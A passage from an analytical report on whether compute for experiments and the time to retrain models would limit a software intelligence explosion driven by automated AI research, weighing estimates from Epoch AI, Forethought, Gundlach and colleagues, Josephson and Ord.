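In the frontier version, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-full-size experiments is the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation that Whitfill and Wu fit, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly automatic. They acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

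They also argue against the baseline: if raw compute were the right way to measure experiments, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes completely. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that the frontier version is right, since both versions could be wrong.

Both versions have other limitations. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The study also treats all researchers as equally good. Companies may have bought more compute because AI had become profitable rather than because chips had become cheap, which would bias the baseline estimate of σ upward. On balance, the study shows clearly why the definition of an experiment matters, but it is weak evidence about the size of σ under either definition.

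### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Before this study, people who worried that compute would be a bottleneck had to use estimates from other industries. In its case for broad automation, Epoch AI cites Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concludes that a software-only explosion with the same σ would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

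Tom Davidson answers this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. He isn't sure where the tenfold figure comes from, but something like it follows from the formula. With ρ = −0.4 (close to σ = 0.7) and a = 0.5, s falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 by the time research labour has grown tenfold, so progress would still be accelerating only if r were above 3.5. With the usual estimates of r, it wouldn't accelerate at all.

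The weak part of the argument is therefore the analogy with factories rather than the formula. Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the analogy. One is that studies of manufacturing typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

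Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested this is because people eventually invent ways of working that suit the new balance of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over 20 years it can reorganise. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems too optimistic if developing a new way of doing research requires experiments, as it probably would.

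Among the areas of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. Epoch also notes that better programming tools have automated a lot of research work for decades without dramatically accelerating progress.

Both observations fit the idea that experiments matter, but neither is strong evidence about σ. Compute and progress could grow together even if researchers could substitute well for experiments, because companies were buying more of everything. Earlier tools automated only parts of the researcher's job, so the remaining human parts may have held progress back. Epoch AI itself calls the evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

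### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, so a laboratory can run more of them without more chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips.

If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles too, whatever σ is, because neither input gets scarcer relative to the other. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again, and the ceilings in the table no longer apply.

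The sceptic answers that the laboratory needs to know what works in its newest and largest models, so more experiments on models of last year's ability don't help. Better algorithms make the newest models more capable, but a test at 1% of their size still uses 1% of their compute. On this view, the number of useful experiments stays fixed as long as the number of chips does.

The truth could easily lie in between. Suppose the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^k, where k = 1 is Davidson's case and k = 0 is the sceptic's. If σ is below 1 and k is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input and research effort grows in proportion to A^k. Progress then keeps accelerating only if

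k × r > 1

With r = 1.4, k has to be above 0.71, so each doubling of efficiency has to cut the compute that a useful experiment needs by at least 39%, compared with 50% in Davidson's case. With r = 1.2, the cut has to be at least 44%. This is demanding because making a finished model more efficient to run may do little to reduce the compute needed to train test models. Epoch AI also warned, in its article on the returns to software research, that progress in software might not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need.

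Forethought replies that if progress depended on near-full-size experiments, as the sceptic claims, it should have slowed over the past ten years, but it didn't. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of such experiments that the world can run has fallen considerably.

This is a good objection, but the worldwide number may not be the one that matters. A company can keep running large experiments if it increases its research budget along with its training runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent nine dollars on other research and development for each dollar on final runs. At that ratio, a company could in principle afford about 900 experiments at 1% of the cost of its final runs, so the leading companies may never have been short of such experiments. The number of researchers also grew during those years, which could have hidden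 some of the effect.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

A laboratory could also learn more from the same compute by predicting the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, stopping unpromising runs early, or choosing tests more carefully. If AI researchers learned ten times as much from each unit of compute, E would in effect be ten times as large, and a ceiling of 5.7 would become 57.

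Researchers' ability probably matters a lot here. Forethought reports a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones.

Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, and part of this gain may already be in the formula. Choosing experiments more carefully is one of the main ways researchers replace compute, so it is part of what σ measures. Multiplying E by ten for better choices and also raising σ for the same reason would count the improvement twice. Small tests may also be unreliable. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

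In the extreme case, an enormous number of AIs could simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example, since it would be absurdly wasteful. It shows that the limit compute places on experiments isn't absolute in principle, but it doesn't change what a laboratory could do with a realistic number of chips, because the AIs would need chips too.

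### Are the ceilings too low to believe?

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With a = 0.5, these imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. After listing what abundant, very capable AI researchers could do and talking to people in the field, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

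This is more an intuition about the answer than evidence for it, and he accepts that a sceptic could say the ceiling is low. His threshold of 30 also depends on a. If a is 1/3, even ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, so anyone who thinks a ceiling that low is impossible would have to put ρ even closer to zero.

The history of compute is a better reason to doubt strong complementarity, at least when the input is raw compute. The two inputs play the same role in the formula, so if unlimited labour can't raise research effort more than 5.7-fold, unlimited compute with fixed labour can't either. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have recently grown two- to threefold. If σ were well below 1, researchers should by now have more compute than they can use, and companies should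 be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its research and development compute to cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before.

The frontier version still holds despite this objection, because the number of near-full-size experiments has grown far less than raw compute, if at all. So the sceptic's case depends more on the claim that useful experiments must get larger as models do than on factories or σ in general.

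Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. That requires nearly 17 doublings, or an average of one every 22 days, which is about 5.5 times as fast as in the earlier examples, where efficiency doubled every four months. A ceiling of 5.7 would just about rule this out, because ideas would keep getting harder to find, but a ceiling of 32 would not. Davidson expects compute to matter mainly in the later stages.

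### How to measure σ

The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings from the four laboratories inconclusive. They suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. To save money, the company could vary the number of AI workers instead of human ones. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

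The survey would be a poor way to estimate σ, because the effect of doubling an input depends little on σ. With a = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1 and 47% if σ is 2.58, and no manager could estimate the effect precisely enough to tell these apart. The answers would be more useful for estimating a, which is also worth knowing.

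The differences are very large with a hundredfold change, which AI workers make affordable. A company could set up four kinds of team, each with a little or a lot of AI labour and a little or a lot of compute for experiments. The table shows how much 100 times the labour would multiply research effort.

| σ | Teams with little compute | Teams with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
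| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 2.8 |

σ would be below 1 if extra labour helped the compute-rich teams much more than the others, and above 1 if it helped them less. The comparison doesn't require knowing a or λ beforehand, but the AI workers would have to be able to do the whole job, or the result would partly reflect the tasks they can't do.

The company would also have to repeat the trial with a larger target model to find out whether the compute needed for a useful experiment rises in step with the model. The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's estimate differ on this point. Running the same trial before and after a large gain in algorithmic efficiency would also give a value for k. Only a company with a great deal of compute could do all this, and it could not use the chips in the trial for its ordinary research.

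## Ideas that must be rebuilt at scale, and the time that takes

An experiment can show that a new training method works, but the discovery doesn't improve existing models, because their weights came from the old method. To benefit, a developer has to train a new model, which takes a great deal of compute and, for the largest models, months. Some other ideas can be used almost immediately, such as the recipe for rehydration salts, which a parent can use the same evening they learn it.

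Some AI improvements, such as clearer instructions for a model, better tools or a more efficient way of running it, work as soon as somebody adopts them. But most of the gains that researchers count as algorithmic efficiency come from better training methods, which help only once a new model is trained with them. How much they help can depend on the model's size.

### Small gains in small models

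Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes less than doubled the compute needed.

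All the tested changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better training data, still explains less than a 100-fold gain.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and found that the transformer's lead grows with compute. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their fitted curves imply that halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. When the curves are extended to the compute used for notable models in 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer is equivalent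 to multiplying compute by 352.

The rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text is another advance that depends on scale. A version published in 2020 gave too little compute to the text, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction hardly matters for models of the size used to derive the 2020 rule, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Improvements that help equally at every size contribute only another factor of 2.6, bringing the combined factor to about 3,360.

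Cunningham and colleagues say the study found progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The first figure fits a 100-fold gain over 11 years. The second is closer to the old 22,000-fold estimate than to a 3,360-fold gain, which works out at 2.1 times a year over the same period.

The frontier figure is very uncertain, because it applies to training runs tens of thousands of times larger than any in the study. If the true difference between the two slopes is within 25% of the measured value, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Nobody has spent years learning to train very large LSTMs, so they might do better than the curves suggest. But the transformer's lead did grow over the range the study tested, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of error to 29 at a lower one.

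### A developer with every idea and no new chips

A small company that obtained all the published and secret training methods would still gain much less from them than a large company would. The methods are non-rival, but some of their value depends on how much compute a company has.

For a large developer with fixed chips, the effect is harder to see. Suppose it keeps training larger and larger transformers of a type that uses only part of its weights for each word. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% a year, even if nobody had a new idea. Compared with ordinary transformers, it would stay twice as high. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency can appear to grow exponentially or not at all, depending on whether the comparison is with an old method or a current one.

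If the developer stops adding chips, this apparent progress stops too, so estimates of r from years of rapidly growing compute may be too high. For language models, the central estimate of r was 1.89. If efficiency on fixed chips improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, r would fall to about 0.84. If the starting rate were 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, the same fall to 1.5-fold would lower r to about 1.03.

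That calculation is pessimistic, because a leading laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have many. Someone who had the chips of 2023 in 2012 would have got the full 3,360-fold gain from the next 11 years of ideas, but most of it would have come in one jump in 2017, when the transformer appeared. Progress on fixed chips would therefore depend heavily on finding more inventions of that kind. AI researchers might find them often, but only one appeared during the study period.

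Scale could therefore affect whether progress accelerates and how fast it goes. If the best remaining ideas work only in models too large for the developer's chips, scale would also limit what better software could achieve.

### Can small experiments find the big ideas?

A laboratory might also overlook an idea whose value doesn't show in small tests. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past advances by whether they help small models. In an article for Epoch AI, he reports that three advances that do help together reduced the compute needed for a model with 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. Advances that need scale, above all the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. He roughly estimates that advances of this second kind account for 99% of the total gain.

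One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. The 2019 tests mostly used small models that had plenty of memory, so the technique seemed to offer little. It became important when models grew.

The transformer doesn't fit this category so well. Josephson defines an advance that needs scale as one that does little for small models or even harms them, but Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's lead growing in models much smaller than his. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips. Josephson also acknowledges that nearly all the advances he found in this category were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure depends largely on how one classifies a single invention.

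Their experiments also support Tom Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from small tests. To decide to build a new design, a laboratory needs to know that the design is better and that its advantage grows with size, but not whether it will save a factor of 500 or 30,000.

Extrapolation can still go wrong. Chan and colleagues cite two studies to show that extrapolation is possible: a 2020 study of how models improve with size and a 2022 study that corrected it. The 2020 study was wrong partly because its models were too small. Companies that followed its advice would have trained models inefficiently until somebody ran larger tests.

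Josephson replies to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers could have used a few years ago. Such tests may be large enough to reveal a promising idea without a full-size run. This is a good argument that access to compute matters, but it also suggests that a laboratory with a large, fixed stock of chips could keep making discoveries. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta trained one of its models in 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson says the ideas that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

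### When every generation takes three months

A developer can reach a larger scale on the same chips by training for longer, but this delays the next model. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can already take three months or more.

Ord argues that such delays change the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. He uses "generation time" to mean the time for one full round of feedback, from an AI system's research to a successor that does research itself. The growth equations earlier in the report treat feedback as continuous, which works well for a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, but less well when each step takes months.

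Suppose that each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current efficiency, so that the gains grow every time:

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3.3 million |

If the same feedback were continuous, efficiency would become infinite after three months, but with separate generations it only doubles in that time. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds however quickly the gains grow.

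Now suppose that the first generation takes three months and that, as in Solomonoff's example, each later one takes half as long as the one before:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

Infinitely many generations now fit into half a year, so the total gain in efficiency becomes infinite at six months even if each generation adds the same fixed amount. The same is true if the gains shrink, provided they don't shrink too quickly. But the 21st generation would have to finish in under eight seconds, so a real process would stop following the model long before then.

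The time per generation also has to shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps. If generations take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the first thousand take only about 22 months, but the total still grows without limit as generations are added, so there is no asymptote.

This makes a falling doubling time a poor warning sign of an asymptote. In the table, efficiency doubles nearly 11 times during the fifth generation, or about once every eight days, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero. But there is no asymptote, because each generation still takes three months.

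### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The usual growth equation has no room for this kind of progress. It can be written as

Ȧ = kA^p

where k is a constant. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and with p even slightly above 1, it reaches an asymptote. Ord points out that other equations give results in between, such as

Ȧ = kA log A

Here each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. This could happen if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they could use one another's findings. Growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

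In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. But once each round takes some minimum time, this behavior is normal if the gains grow more than proportionally with A. So if a laboratory's capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating, but that wouldn't show that an asymptote was coming.

A fixed generation time rules out the asymptote but not an intelligence explosion. A 3.3 million-fold gain in 15 months would certainly be one, so for most practical purposes the difference is smaller than it sounds.

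Rebuilding does cause a delay. In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.35, if the AI researchers are replaced only once every three months, by a new model that includes everything found in the previous three, research becomes ten times as fast after about 48 months instead of 36. Ord himself warns that progress can be dangerously fast without an asymptote, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

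### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

A laboratory can make its training runs shorter than three months. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given capability, the laboratory can train an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable one in the same time.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much this choice slows acceleration. Suppose efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. Training also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast, so the laboratory uses a sixth doubling to shorten its runs. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer.

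If doubling the pace takes N doublings of efficiency, then λ−β in the growth equation is 1/N. Retraining changes this to 1/(N+1), which is still positive. In the accelerating case from earlier, the exponent falls from 0.15 to about 0.13 and the asymptote moves from about 40 months to 46. So retraining would slow the acceleration without reversing it, as long as runs can keep getting shorter. Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast. For example, if one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise that to two.

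Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over research suddenly, before the laboratory has time to shorten its runs. Efficiency at first doubles about once a month or faster. The table shows how many months pass before the simulation reaches infinity.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
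| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become shorter before it starts or developers find large gains that don't require retraining.

Part of this delay comes from research getting less compute, rather than from waiting for models to train. The version with retraining uses half its compute for training, while the version without it uses all its compute for research. The figures are also rough. The text says that effective training compute has grown 100-fold after 200 days, but the accompanying table shows only a 13-fold increase.

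The 20% delay is a better guide than the threefold one if automation arrives gradually enough for laboratories to shorten their training runs first. AI already does a substantial part of the research at some laboratories, which gives them time and a reason to do so. That makes the smaller delay more plausible, but it is hard to know how far runs can shrink. Training adjusts the weights in a sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so more chips can't shorten it indefinitely. Shorter runs on the same chips also use less compute, so ideas that work best at scale would add less.

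### Improving one model repeatedly

Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better software to work with. Chan and colleagues list this as a way around long training runs but say it is unclear how much it can help.

The gains have sometimes been large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped as much as using up to ten times the compute in the main stage of training, although such models cost much more to run. Developers produced these gains largely by training existing models further rather than starting again each time.

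Ord doubts that the fastest kinds of improvement can continue for long by themselves. An AI could rewrite the software around it in seconds and then use the new version to rewrite it again, but the gains would probably soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training take months to put into use, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

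The main training run could therefore cause only occasional delays between many quicker improvements. A laboratory might get most of a model's possible improvement within weeks, then wait for a better model to finish training. How much this slows progress depends on how much of the gain from new ideas can be added to an existing model. Nobody outside the laboratories seems to have measured that share.

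### A limit on speed

Even if runs keep getting shorter, they probably can't shrink to nothing. Suppose generations start at three months and halve each time, but none can take less than a week. They reach that limit in the fifth generation, after less than six months. If each later generation doubles efficiency, growth from then on is exponential, with a doubling every week.

This ceiling on speed stops acceleration, but only after progress has become about 17 times as fast as a doubling every four months. If each generation brings a larger gain than the last, growth keeps accelerating even when every generation takes the same amount of time.

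Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If AI took over more of the research and these times stayed at several months, training would be slowing the feedback loop. If they fell from months to weeks, outsiders would have much less time to respond to each new model.
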